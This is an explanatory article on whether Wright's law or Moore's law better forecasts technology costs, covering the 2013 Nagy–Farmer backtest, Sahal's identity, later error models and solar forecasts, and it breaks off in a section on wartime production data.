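# Wright's law versus Moore's law: the 2013 backtest by Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik

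## The competing formulas and the cost data

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six published formulas for technological progress on historical data for 62 technologies to see which best predicted a product's future cost. Wright's law, which relates cost to the total amount produced so far, gave the best forecasts. Moore's law, which relates cost to time, was nearly as accurate.

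Both laws concern unit cost, which is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a product, or its price where nobody outside the industry knows the cost. The unit might be a transistor, a kilogram of aluminium or a watt of solar panel. Many products get cheaper by a roughly steady percentage for decades, and planners rely on that regularity, for instance when they estimate what it will cost to limit climate change. The choice of law matters to them because a buyer can simply wait if cost falls with time, but if production makes cost fall, somebody has to buy the expensive early units, and a government that buys more of them gets the cheap ones sooner.

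### Six formulas

Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the older of the two laws in 1936. As Mishina recounts in *Learning by New Experiences*, Wright plotted the cost of airplanes, and the components of that cost, against each airplane's sequence number in production. The curves were straight lines on logarithmic scales. He had little data, with fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in another. His hypothesis was also narrower than the modern law. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* describes it as a hypothesis about labour cost, averaged over all the airplanes built so far.

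In its modern form, Wright's law is the hypothesis that unit cost falls by a constant percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production, or experience, is the total produced so far. The formula is $y = Bx^{-w}$, where $y$ is unit cost, $x$ is cumulative production, and $B$ and $w$ are constants. Each doubling multiplies cost by $2^{-w}$, so the learning rate is $1 - 2^{-w}$. Mishina fitted the same curve to the labour hours used to build Boeing's B-17 bomber during the Second World War and found an exponent of 0.472, or a learning rate of 27.9%.

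Gordon Moore's law was originally about the number of components on a chip rather than their cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965), then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, looked at the number of components per chip at which each component costs least. That number was 50 and had roughly doubled every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. His trend line ran through five points from 1959 to 1964, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's page on the article's origins. He separately predicted that by 1970 a component would cost a tenth as much to make, a fall of 37% a year.

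The generalised Moore's law extends the exponential form of Moore's law from chips to any technology. It is the hypothesis that a technology's unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year, so that $y = Be^{-mt}$, where $y$ is the unit cost, $t$ is the year, and $B$ and $m$ are constants for that technology. Beer and transistors can both follow this formula, with the cost of beer falling more slowly.

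Both laws become straight lines when you take logarithms, and Nagy and colleagues wrote all six competing formulas in logarithmic form. In the table, $q_t$ is production during year $t$ and $x_t$ is cumulative production through the end of that year, so $x_t - q_t$ is cumulative production before year $t$. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ differ between formulas, and each equation has a noise term.

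| Formula | In symbols | Cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | $\log y_t = at + b$ | time |
| Wright | $\log y_t = a \log x_t + b$ | cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | $\log y_t = a \log(x_t - q_t) + b$ | cumulative production a year earlier |
| Goddard | $\log y_t = a \log q_t + b$ | annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | $\log y_t = a \log q_t + c \log(x_t - q_t) + b$ | annual production and past cumulative production |
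| Nordhaus | $\log y_t = at + c \log x_t + b$ | time and cumulative production |

Each formula reflects a view about what causes progress. People usually interpret Wright's law as learning by doing, where cumulative production is a proxy for effort and the knowledge gained from that effort accumulates without loss. The lagged version assumes the same cause with a year's delay. Under Moore's law, progress is inexorable, and nothing a firm or government controls, such as research spending, changes its pace. Goddard, in the 1982 article "Debunking the learning curve", attributed progress to economies of scale, meaning that a factory with a large yearly output makes each unit more cheaply. The Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula allows for both scale and learning. Nordhaus combined learning with progress that comes from outside the industry.

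Scale and learning are hard to tell apart because annual and cumulative production rise together while an industry grows, and statistics alone can rarely separate their effects. Wright's own list of causes included both more proficient workers and the spreading of set-up time over more airplanes. Mishina points out that the list nearly matches Adam Smith's explanation of why large pin factories are efficient. Cases where output shrinks are more useful. Boeing's Seattle plant delivered 362 B-17s in March 1944 but only 100 in December, as it switched to a newer bomber. Labour per airframe fell to 15,316 hours in August, then rose again to 21,357 by December. Goddard's formula can account for that increase, but Wright's cannot, because cumulative production kept rising. This is not a clean test, since the switch itself may have disrupted the work.

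Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, after whom the fifth formula is named, also found evidence against treating cumulative production as a cause of falling costs. In *What's Experience Got to Do With It?* (2000), they studied 221 specialty chemicals from one large company. Cost tracked production experience most closely in products on which the company had run specific initiatives, above all research into its production processes. Production experience had generally neither prompted nor informed that research. But past output was associated with expected future output, and a firm that expects to make a lot of a product has good reason to work on reducing its cost.

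The Nordhaus formula predicts cost from both time and cumulative production. If cumulative production doubles every year, a regression can't separate the two effects, because each additional year also brings one additional doubling.

Devendra Sahal is often mentioned alongside the six competing formulas, but he contributed an explanation rather than a seventh. He pointed out in 1979 that if cost falls exponentially while cumulative production grows exponentially, Wright's law follows.

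### Scoring a forecast about the past

Nagy and colleagues compared the formulas by hindcasting, also called backtesting. They fitted each formula using only data from before a chosen past date, then scored its forecasts against the costs that followed.

Suppose a product costs 100, 90 and 81 dollars in three successive years, while cumulative production is 10, 20 and 40. Cost has fallen 10% per year and 10% per doubling of cumulative production, so Moore's law and Wright's law both fit perfectly. In the fourth year, a boom raises cumulative production to 160, which is two more doublings. Moore's law predicts one more 10% drop, to 72.9 dollars, while Wright's law predicts two, to 65.6. The lagged version of Wright's law also predicts 72.9, because it uses cumulative production at the start of the year, which was still 40. The boom would affect its next forecast. Goddard's formula uses yearly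 output, which was 10, 10 and 20 in the first three years and 120 in the fourth, and predicts a cost of about 54.

The log error is the logarithm, here to base ten, of actual cost divided by forecast cost. If the actual cost is 70, the error is log(70/72.9), or −0.018, for Moore's formula and log(70/65.6), or +0.028, for Wright's. A negative error means the forecast was too high. Moore's formula is closer here, with a miss of about 4% against about 6%. An error of 0.5 in either direction means a miss by a factor of about three, and it counts the same for a machine that costs a million dollars as for a transistor that costs a fraction of a cent. This keeps the expensive early years of each technology from dominating the score.

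For each formula and each technology, Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik chose a past year, fitted the formula by ordinary least squares to all the data before it, and forecast the later years on record. They then repeated the procedure from other starting years. A forecast's horizon is the number of years between the date it is made and the date it is for. Testing forecasts this way is stricter than checking how well a curve fits the past, because a formula with an extra constant can nearly always be adjusted to fit old data and may still forecast badly.

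The comparison favours Wright's law in one respect. Wright's formula uses the target year's cumulative production, which a hindcast can take from the historical record, while Moore's uses only the date. A real forecaster in year three of the example would have had to predict the jump to 160. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting from production requires this additional step.

The forecasts also depend on whether cost shocks are assumed to last. In a trend-line model, cost scatters around a fixed line and shocks do not last. In a random walk with drift, cost changes each year by an average amount plus a shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a shortage of raw material pushes a product's cost 20% above its trend, the trend-line model's best forecast for next year is back on the old line, while the random walk's forecast starts from today's cost and the 20% stays in every later forecast.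 Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik used trend lines, partly because earlier writers had presented the laws that way. Solar costs had recently risen above trend, so their forecast for solar electricity drops sharply in the first year. Farmer and Lafond later argued for the random walk.

### Where the numbers come from

The 62 histories come from the Performance Curve Database, which Nagy and collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute from research articles, government reports, market research and other published sources. The 2013 test included only technologies with an unchanging functional unit and at least 10 years of cost and production figures with no gaps. These annual series cover 10 to 39 years and fall into four categories: chemical, hardware, energy and other. The series for aluminium, magnesium, transistors and DRAM, the standard computer memory chip, are among the longest.

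Nagy and colleagues used all the data they could find, and argued that with many independent data sets any biases should be random, not systematic. That argument is weaker if the data sets share a source or a reason for being compiled, and many of them do. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, who used nearly the same data in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), warn that the database grew out of experience curves in the published literature and is not a representative sample. Researchers have little reason to publish an experience curve for a product whose cost stayed flat. A technology abandoned after six years also could not have met the ten-year rule.

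Many of the chemical series come from a single book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The firm had named the experience curve in 1966 and used it in advising clients. Henderson, in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, an article on the firm's site, calls the effect "so universal that its absence is almost a warning of mismanagement". The firm was not looking for counterexamples, though that doesn't make its numbers wrong. The chemical series also end just before the oil shock of 1973 raised the price of the industry's main raw material.

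Researchers often use prices in place of costs. Lafond and colleagues note that this biases the result whenever the two move at different rates, as they will if a firm sets its prices with future learning in mind. Henderson describes one such pattern in semiconductors, where prices stayed flat for long periods and then fell steeply. A learning rate estimated from those prices would depend heavily on which years the series covered.

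Quality changes as well. Televisions from the end of a data series are much better than those from the beginning, so cost per set understates the progress. The kilowatt-hour is an ideal unit for electricity, but cleaner and safer power stations cost more, and the extra cost looks like technological decline. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, wanted to correct for such changes but found the work prohibitive, and dropping every questionable case would have left them with little data. They expect cleaner data to improve forecasts, so they treat their results as a lower bound on how accurate forecasts can be.

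Some technologies appear more than once. Farmer and Lafond added a few series from elsewhere, then removed near-duplicates, leaving 66. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) republishes that set, which covers 1929 to 2013. The set still contains two series each for low-density polyethylene and aluminium.

From the 66, Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 whose cost had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They label 39 of the 53 as chemicals, which include metals, and only four as hardware: transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes. Lafond and colleagues used 51 of the 53, dropping DNA sequencing because they had no production figures for it and the electric range, a kitchen stove, because its production showed no growth. They needed the growth rate to estimate missing early output, since most series begin when a product is already some years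 old. They divided the first recorded year's production by the growth rate, which is impossible when growth is zero. When growth is slow, as for milk, the estimate is very large and raises the fitted exponent.

The cut from 66 to 53 technologies matters most for interpreting the later findings. The 13 rejected technologies include refined sugar, maize, motor gasoline, crude oil and nuclear electricity, and the cut removed six of the ten energy series. For crude oil and nuclear power, the estimated cost trend was upward, by about 14% a year for nuclear. Farmer and Lafond reasonably wanted to study technologies that improve, and they report that their basic results hold up when they remove various parts of the data. But they applied the significance test to each complete series, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. Their results, and those of Lafond and colleagues,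 therefore show how well one can forecast a technology that is already getting cheaper, but not how likely a new technology is to get cheaper.

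## The 2013 backtest and why the two laws nearly tied

### From errors to a score

The hindcasts produced thousands of log errors for each formula. A plain average would have given far more weight to technologies with long records. A 39-year series can yield about 700 forecasts, many of them for a decade or more ahead, while a ten-year series yields fewer than 40, all short-range. Nagy and colleagues therefore modelled how the error grows with the forecast horizon.

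They dropped the sign of each log error and took its square root. The square root has no economic meaning. They had tried a range of power transformations, and under this one a straight line best described how errors grow. For a formula $f$, a data set $d$ and a horizon of $h$ years, the model is

$$\sqrt{|\text{log error}|} = (a_f + a_d) + (b_f + b_d)\,h + \text{noise}.$$

The intercept $a_f$ is the root error that a formula starts with, and the slope $b_f$ is the amount each further year adds. The terms $a_d$ and $b_d$ shift the line for technologies that are easier or harder to forecast than average. Nagy and colleagues treated these pairs as random draws from a two-dimensional normal distribution, which takes three parameters instead of the 124 needed to estimate a separate pair for each of the 62 technologies. This assumes what they call their key postulate, that the same kind of process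 generates the costs of every technology and only the parameters differ.

The model had to fit 37,745 errors, which are far from independent. A forecast made in 1980 for 1990 and one made in 1981 for 1990 share nearly all their data and the same outcome, so if one is too low, the other probably is too. The noise term allows for this by letting the correlation between two errors for the same formula and technology fade as their starting dates and target dates move apart. It also lets the noise grow with the expected error. This adds three parameters, for a total of 16, including an intercept and a slope for each of the five formulas. All the errors come from just 62 histories, some of them of closely related products.

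Nagy and colleagues compared five formulas after removing a sixth, the Nordhaus formula, which predicts cost from both time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but produced large, erratic forecast errors. For example, suppose cost has fallen by 10% a year and cumulative production has grown by 20% a year, both in logarithmic terms. The formula $\log y = at + c\log x$ then fits perfectly whenever $a + 0.2c = -0.1$. One solution attributes the whole fall in cost to production, with $a = 0$ and $c = -0.5$. Another combines a cost increase of 50% a year with a very large learning effect, with $a = 0.5$ and $c = -3$. In real data, small amounts of noise determine which pair the regression picks. If production growth then slows to 10%, the first solution predicts that cost will fall by 5% a year and the second that it will rise by 20%.

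### A narrow win for Wright

The lines for the other five formulas lie close together, with intercepts from 0.16 to 0.19 and slopes from 0.024 to 0.028 a year. Goddard's formula, which uses annual production, has a significantly higher intercept than any of the others, so it does worse at short horizons. The Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula has a significantly steeper slope than Goddard's and both versions of Wright's, so it does worse at long horizons. Nagy and colleagues attribute this to its extra constant, which makes it prone to overfitting. Moore's slope is also steeper than Wright's, and the case for ranking Wright's law above Moore's rests mainly on this difference, which is right at the 5% threshold for statistical significance.

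Goddard's early disadvantage is some evidence on whether scale or learning makes products cheaper. If only scale mattered, annual production should predict cost as well as cumulative production does. It predicts cost slightly less well, which Nagy and colleagues take as a sign of learning. But the difference is small, so they think economies of scale matter too. They could not separate the two effects more clearly because annual production rarely fell much in their data.

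The paper's abstract gives the growth of the error as "a typical rate of 2.5% per year", which is easy to misread. It sounds as if a forecast goes wrong by another 2.5% each year, or by about 28% after ten years. The actual claim is that each year adds 0.025 to the square root of a base-ten logarithm. Take a typical intercept of 0.17. At ten years the root error is 0.17 + 0.25 = 0.42. Its square is about 0.18, and $10^{0.18}$ is about 1.5, so the forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. At twenty years the root error is 0.67, and the factor is 2.8. If the forecast was 100 dollars, a typical miss would put the actual cost at about 280 dollars or about 36. (Squaring an average root gives a little less than the average log error, so these figures are slightly kind to the forecasts.)

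The choice of formula changes these numbers only modestly. With the intercept held at 0.17, the lowest of the five slopes gives a factor of 2.6 at twenty years and the highest gives 3.4. The choice of technology matters much more. The adjustments to the slope for individual data sets run from about −0.018 to 0.015, so the twenty-year factor ranges from 1.25 to nearly 9. Nagy and colleagues estimate that the differences between data sets are about ten times as large as the differences between formulas. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast, but some of these costs hardly moved, which makes the accuracy less impressive. In the data that Lafond and colleagues used, sodium got cheaper by 1.3% a year and aluminium by 1.5%.

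### Sahal's identity

Erin Baker, an engineering professor who was not involved in the work, called the equal fit of the two laws "surprising and useful" in MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology*. The algebra that Sahal published in 1979 makes the result much less surprising than it would be if the laws were rival theories of progress, one based on time and the other on effort.

Start with Moore's law, $y = Be^{-mt}$, and suppose that cumulative production also grows exponentially, so that $x = Ae^{gt}$. The second equation can be solved for time: $t = \frac{1}{g}\ln(x/A)$. Substituting this into the first gives

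$$y = B\left(\frac{x}{A}\right)^{-m/g} = \left(BA^{m/g}\right)x^{-m/g}.$$

This is Wright's law with exponent $w = m/g$, the rate at which cost falls divided by the rate at which cumulative production grows. The derivation doesn't involve learning. Even if an industry's costs fell exponentially for reasons unrelated to its output, plotting cost against cumulative production would still give a straight line on logarithmic scales, as long as output grew exponentially. Conversely, if production does lower cost as Wright's law describes, exponential growth in production will make cost follow Moore's law.

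Solar modules match the identity almost exactly. In Lafond and colleagues' data, which span 41 years, the natural logarithm of cost fell by 0.121 a year on average and that of cumulative production rose by 0.318, a ratio of −0.381. They also estimated the exponent directly, by comparing yearly changes in cost with yearly changes in cumulative production, and got −0.380. Cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years, and cost fell by 23% with each doubling, which is the learning rate. For DRAM, the logarithm of cost fell by 0.446 a year and that of cumulative production rose by 0.634, a ratio of −0.703, while the directly estimated exponent was −0.680. The ratio implies a learning rate of 39%, and the estimated exponent implies 38%.

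Nagy and colleagues made the same comparison for all 62 technologies, and the points cluster tightly along the line where the two values are equal. They conclude that Sahal was right. But if the logarithm of cumulative production rose in a perfectly straight line over time, the fitted Wright exponent would equal the ratio of the two fitted trends however cost changed, because regressing on the logarithm of production would then be equivalent to regressing on time. The tight cluster therefore mainly confirms that cumulative production grew at a nearly constant rate. This was the 2013 paper's new empirical finding, which Nagy and colleagues describe as a regularity that nobody had observed before.

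Cumulative production stays regular even when factories close, wars start and demand collapses, partly because a running total smooths out changes in annual output. Suppose an industry has made 1,000 units and plans to make 100 more this year. If a strike halves this year's output, cumulative production ends the year at 1,050 instead of 1,100, less than 5% below plan. The smoothing is stronger in slower-growing industries, because their past output is larger relative to a single year's.

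Lafond and colleagues showed that if the logarithm of annual production follows a random walk with drift $g$ and volatility $\sigma_q$, the yearly growth of cumulative production has a volatility of roughly $\sigma_q\sqrt{\tanh(g/2)}$. When $g$ is positive, $\tanh(g/2)$ lies between zero and one, so cumulative production always fluctuates less than annual production. With growth of 10% a year and volatility of 10%, the formula gives about 2.2%. For primary aluminium, the measured volatility was 0.256 for annual production and 0.040 for cumulative production. The formula gives 0.054 for the latter, so it is only approximate. When cumulative production rises this steadily, a regression on it gives almost the same forecasts as a regression on time.

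### Testing the tie again

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, modeling cost as a random walk instead of using trend lines. They fitted each law to a moving window of only six years and started every forecast from the latest known cost. They also divided each error by the technology's own volatility, so that a volatile series like DRAM would not dominate the results over a stable one like sodium.

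The two laws remained nearly tied under all these changes. When forecasts from Moore's law were too high, those from Wright's law usually were too, by a similar amount. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, most visibly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to judge by. The two tests use different assumptions about how cost shocks behave but give the same result, so the near tie can't be an artefact of either model. It much more likely comes from the smoothness of cumulative production.

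Only data from technologies with erratic production can distinguish the two laws. If Wright's law is true, it should do better on these technologies, because swings in production let a regression measure the effect of production more precisely. Lafond and colleagues report, for each technology, how much of the yearly change in log cost each law leaves unexplained. The table gives their figures for the five technologies whose cumulative production grew most unevenly. Lower is better in the last two columns.

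| Technology | Volatility of growth in cumulative production | Unexplained by Moore's law | Unexplained by Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser diodes | 0.633 | 0.202 | 0.227 |
| Wind turbines | 0.337 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Primary magnesium | 0.211 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| Titanium sponge | 0.196 | 0.099 | 0.075 |
| Polystyrene | 0.149 | 0.086 | 0.097 |

Titanium sponge, the porous raw form of the metal, is the best case for Wright's law. Its cost changes followed the fluctuations in production, and Wright's law leaves about a quarter less of the variation in cost unexplained than Moore's does. Laser diode production fluctuated even more, but cost did not follow it, and Moore's law fits better. Wright's law fits worse than Moore's in three of the five cases and clearly better in only one. Five technologies are too few to settle the question, and these figures measure fit to the whole history,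 not forecasting skill. Still, Wright's law did not consistently fit better even in these cases, where it had the best chance of doing so.

An earlier test had a very different result. Alberth (2007), in *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, tested experience curves on 12 technologies, including solar modules, Brazilian ethanol, gas turbines and the Ford Model T. According to Lafond and colleagues, the experience curve was "vastly superior" to a time trend in the version published in 2008.

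Alberth forecast what a product would cost once the industry had made a given amount, in whatever year that happened, with horizons of one to six doublings of cumulative production. Wright's law predicts that cost directly. Nagy and colleagues, and later Lafond and colleagues, forecast the cost in a given year instead. Alberth also chose technologies that were still in their growth stage and mostly had data for at least three doublings of forecasts. One doubling typically took two to six years, so the pace of growth varied a good deal, which makes forecasts from a time trend worse. The sample was also small, and at six doublings only four technologies had any data left (solar modules, DRAM, laser diodes and one type of gas turbine). The larger tests are the better guide to how the laws compare in general, though Alberth's result may well hold for young industries with uneven growth.

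Alberth's study also shows that a formula can do well on log error and still mislead a buyer. The log errors at one doubling were centred on zero, so actual costs were about as likely to be double the forecast as half of it. If the forecast is 100 dollars, those two outcomes are 200 and 50, which average 125. The forecasts were therefore too low on average in money terms, and the gap grew with the horizon. Forecasts of the total subsidy were even worse. For Brazilian ethanol, Alberth calculated how much extra buyers would have to pay before it could compete with petrol. About 70% of that money had been spent before the experience curve gave an estimate within a factor of ten of the correct total.

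### The advantage of knowing future production

All of these tests used actual future production in the Wright's law forecasts. A real forecaster doesn't have those figures and could most simply assume that production will keep growing at its past rate, but by Sahal's identity that turns Wright's law into Moore's law. For solar modules, multiplying the Wright exponent of −0.380 by production growth of 0.318 gives a fall in log cost of 0.1209 a year, compared with 0.1213 under Moore's law.

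Predicting production separately can make a forecast better or worse. Alberth describes a 2004 review of solar forecasts in which projections missed partly because they extended the latest growth in output, sometimes as high as 50% a year, and that growth did not last. The backtests exclude this source of error because they use the true production figures. Even with those figures, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, so its lead could easily vanish or reverse in real-time forecasting. Moore's law requires only a date, so Lafond and colleagues recommend it as simpler and almost as accurate when production is likely to continue as before. Wright's law is more useful to a government deciding how much to buy, provided that production actually causes cost to fall.

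### When production growth changes

Nagy and colleagues stress that the two laws' predictions would differ if production growth changed, for instance in a solar boom. Testing which law does better in that case requires many technologies whose production did not grow exponentially, and their database had too few.

More recent data suggest that neither law holds exactly as a technology matures. In *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues divided each technology's growth into formative, accelerating and steady phases, following some technologies in several countries. Under Wright's law the learning rate should stay constant, but it rose in 35 of 49 series between the formative and accelerating phases. Under Moore's law costs should fall at a constant yearly rate. That rate rose in only 6 of 19 series between the accelerating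 and steady phases. The second result fits the idea that slower growth brings slower progress, but with 19 series it could be chance.

Moore's law has a more serious problem over very long periods. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six historical trends in storing, transmitting and computing with information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They rejected a constant exponential rate in all six cases, as Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues (2010) had already done in a working paper. Progress was faster than exponential, meaning the yearly percentage improvement increased over time. The 2013 paper concludes from this that Moore's law is a reasonable approximation only over short spans and may do significantly worse than Wright's over longer ones. But Wright's law would do better only if production growth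 had also sped up, and by the right amount. The 2013 test could not check this because its longest series covered 39 years.

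## Later work on forecast errors and on whether production lowers cost

### A formula for the size of the error

The 2013 test ranked formulas by their typical error across many technologies. A planner also needs to know how large the error is likely to be when forecasting a single technology. Farmer and Lafond saw two weaknesses in the 2013 method. Its trend-line forecasts were less accurate at short horizons, and combining errors from different horizons required ad hoc assumptions.

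They rewrote Moore's law as a random walk with drift in the natural logarithm of cost. The volatility, $K$, is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. A forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last $m$ yearly changes in log cost, then projects forward from today's cost at that rate. The intermediate costs cancel out of the average, so it depends only on the first and last costs.

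A forecast $h$ years ahead can miss because of the shocks still to come. If these are independent, their variances add up to $K^2h$. It can also miss because past shocks distorted the estimated drift. An average of $m$ changes has a variance of $K^2/m$, and the forecaster applies the same mistaken drift in every one of the $h$ years, which multiplies that variance by $h^2$. The expected squared error is the sum of the two:

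$$E[\text{error}^2] = K^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right).$$

The second term is larger than the first when the horizon is longer than the history. For a 20-year forecast from five past changes, the terms in brackets are 20 and 80, so most of the error comes from misjudging the drift. With 33 past changes, they are 20 and 12. The forecaster also has to estimate the volatility, which doubles the expected squared error (relative to the estimated volatility) when $m$ is 5 but adds only 7% when $m$ is 33.

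After each error is divided by the technology's volatility and by the square root of the bracketed term, errors in two-year forecasts for DRAM and fifteen-year forecasts for beer should follow the same distribution. Farmer and Lafond could therefore pool errors across technologies and forecast horizons without the 2013 paper's square-root model.

### How well the formula held up

Their test covered 53 improving technologies and 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. Each forecast used only the five latest yearly changes, a short window chosen to leave more years to forecast. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

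Farmer and Lafond's explanation is that shocks are correlated from one year to the next. In their extended model, a fraction $\theta$ of each year's shock recurs the following year. With $\theta = 0.63$, the model matched the errors at every forecast horizon. At that value, a shock that raises cost by 10% one year adds about another 6% the next. Some correlation is expected because many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk makes its successive changes positively correlated.

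Overlapping forecasts share data, so ordinary significance tests don't apply. Farmer and Lafond instead repeatedly simulated artificial cost histories with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real ones, and ran the same forecasts on them. The real errors were consistent with the simulations when $\theta$ was 0.63 and far too large when it was zero. The weakness is that they chose 0.63 to match those same errors. When they estimated $\theta$ from the cost histories themselves, the average was only 0.25, and the real errors were inconsistent with the simulations at that value too. The higher value may also reflect other effects, such as drifts that change over time. Still, this single value fits the errors at 20 horizons.

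Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Beyond that, progress showed signs of running slower than forecast, though few technologies have records long enough to test this.

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable, a pattern they had no prior reason to expect. On their fitted line, a technology with a drift of −0.10 has a volatility of about 0.10, and one with a drift of −0.50 has a volatility of about 0.40.

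### Two solar forecasts and what happened

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 past changes, they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. Over the 17 years to 2030, the drift adds up to −1.7, which multiplies the price by 0.18. This gives a median forecast of about $0.15 per watt in 2013 dollars.

The bracket in the formula for the uncertainty is $17 + 17^2/33$, or 25.8. Multiplying it by $0.15^2$ and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.76. The forecast would have to miss by 1.7, or 2.2 standard deviations, for the price not to fall, which has a probability of about 1%. Correcting for correlated shocks raises the standard deviation to 1.03 and the probability to about 5%, the figure that Farmer and Lafond give.

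The same calculation gives a median of $0.30 for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the module cost that year at $260 per kilowatt, or $0.26 per watt, in 2020 dollars. US inflation between 2013 and 2020 was about 11%, so this is roughly $0.23 in 2013 dollars. Modules were about a quarter cheaper than the median forecast, an error of only a third of a standard deviation. The closeness of the median is more impressive than the fact that the price fell within two standard deviations, because that range runs from $0.07 to $1.29 and would have included almost any plausible price.

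Nagy and colleagues also forecast the cost of solar electricity, using data up to 2009. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. Baumgärtner and Farmer report an average across countries of $97 per megawatt-hour for 2022, which is 9.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 dollars, or about 8 cents in 2009 dollars. That is above the central forecast but within the range, two years after the target date. However, the average gives small, expensive markets the same weight as countries that build solar farms on a huge scale, so the typical kilowatt-hour of solar electricity probably cost less.

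The cost of solar electricity is also harder to forecast than the cost of modules, because it depends on installation, interest rates and sunshine as well as on the panels. In Baumgärtner and Farmer's data, about half of the variation in this cost between countries comes from how much electricity a given capacity yields, and a quarter from the cost of capital.

A single drift can mislead when the parts of a technology improve at different rates. For solar, the costs of modules and of everything else in the installation have both fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbines have got cheaper by about 4% a year, but the rest of a wind farm's installation cost hasn't fallen in almost three decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that bigger turbines are harder to install. As turbines get cheaper, the rest makes up more of the total cost, so they expect the cost of wind power to level off at about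 $35 per megawatt-hour, which a forecast that extended the past trend in total cost would miss.

### Formulas against experts

Most technology forecasts come from experts, so the formulas are useful if they beat expert judgement. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert elicitations for six energy technologies with forecasts from four statistical methods using either Wright's law or Moore's law. In an expert elicitation, specialists give structured estimates of future costs and of their own uncertainty. Meng and colleagues generated forecasts from various past years and scored them against actual costs in 2019.

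The statistical methods performed better than the experts. The statistical ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The statistical medians were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre that took part in the work. The experts' main fault was overconfidence, and their ranges for 2030 are also generally narrower than the statistical ones.

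Both approaches were too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual 2019 cost for five of the six technologies. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite bias at long horizons, though no forecast here looked more than ten years ahead. Meng and colleagues think that widespread policies and social and market forces changed the whole energy sector. If so, the five misses are closer to one shared error than to five independent ones, and they are poor evidence that formulas underestimate progress in general. Meng and colleagues also warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

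Experts may be better at judging a technology's design than at predicting its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Experts rate how complex each component is and how much customisation it needs, and analysts then match the ratings to learning rates observed in other technologies. In tests on solar photovoltaics, concentrated solar power and onshore wind, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The method could help with technologies too new to have the cost history that the formulas need.

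### Does production make cost fall?

Wright's law can guide a government's purchases only if production causes costs to fall. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned that learning curves can seriously mislead when used this way.

One problem is that causation can run backwards, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate Nordhaus's model of this. Cost falls at a rate $a$ for outside reasons and also falls with experience, with a true Wright exponent of $b$. Demand grows at a rate $d$ by itself, and rises by $\varepsilon$ percent for each 1% fall in price. If price equals cost and production grows exponentially, the exponent that a researcher would measure is

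$$w = \frac{a + bd}{a\varepsilon + d}.$$

Suppose there is no learning, so $b = 0$. Cost falls by 5% a year for reasons unrelated to production, demand would grow by 5% a year even at constant prices, and each 1% price cut raises demand by 1%. Production then grows by 10% a year, and the measured exponent is 0.5, which implies a learning rate of 29%. If a government paid to double cumulative production because of that figure, its spending would not lower the cost. If there is some learning, with a true exponent of 0.2, the measured exponent is 0.6, which implies a learning rate of 34% when the true rate is 13%.

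Adding time to the regression usually doesn't solve the problem, for the same reason that the Nordhaus formula forecast badly. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe Levitt and colleagues' study of a car plant, in which time and experience had opposite effects on defects in the weekly data but not in the larger daily data.

Funk and Magee studied technologies before commercial production began and found that they had already improved significantly. Because there was hardly any production, the improvement can't be fully explained by production lowering costs or by lower costs increasing production. Deliberate research is the natural explanation. These cases show that progress doesn't require production experience, but they provide little evidence about what production adds once factories are running, which is the stage that nearly all cost histories cover.

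### The Second World War as an experiment

To measure how production affects cost, researchers need a case where something other than price determined how much people bought, and where output didn't grow exponentially. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found one in American military production during the Second World War, and published the final version of their study in 2022.

Battlefield needs drove the orders. A review board told the War Department in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production rose sharply, levelled off and then fell, so time, output and cumulative output followed different paths. The researchers could therefore regress changes in log cost on changes in log cumulative production, with a constant to capture the fall in cost that would have happened anyway.

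They used three datasets:

| Dataset | Coverage | Measure of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 152 monthly series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | Labour hours per unit |
| Munitions handbooks | 523 products | One early and one late unit cost |
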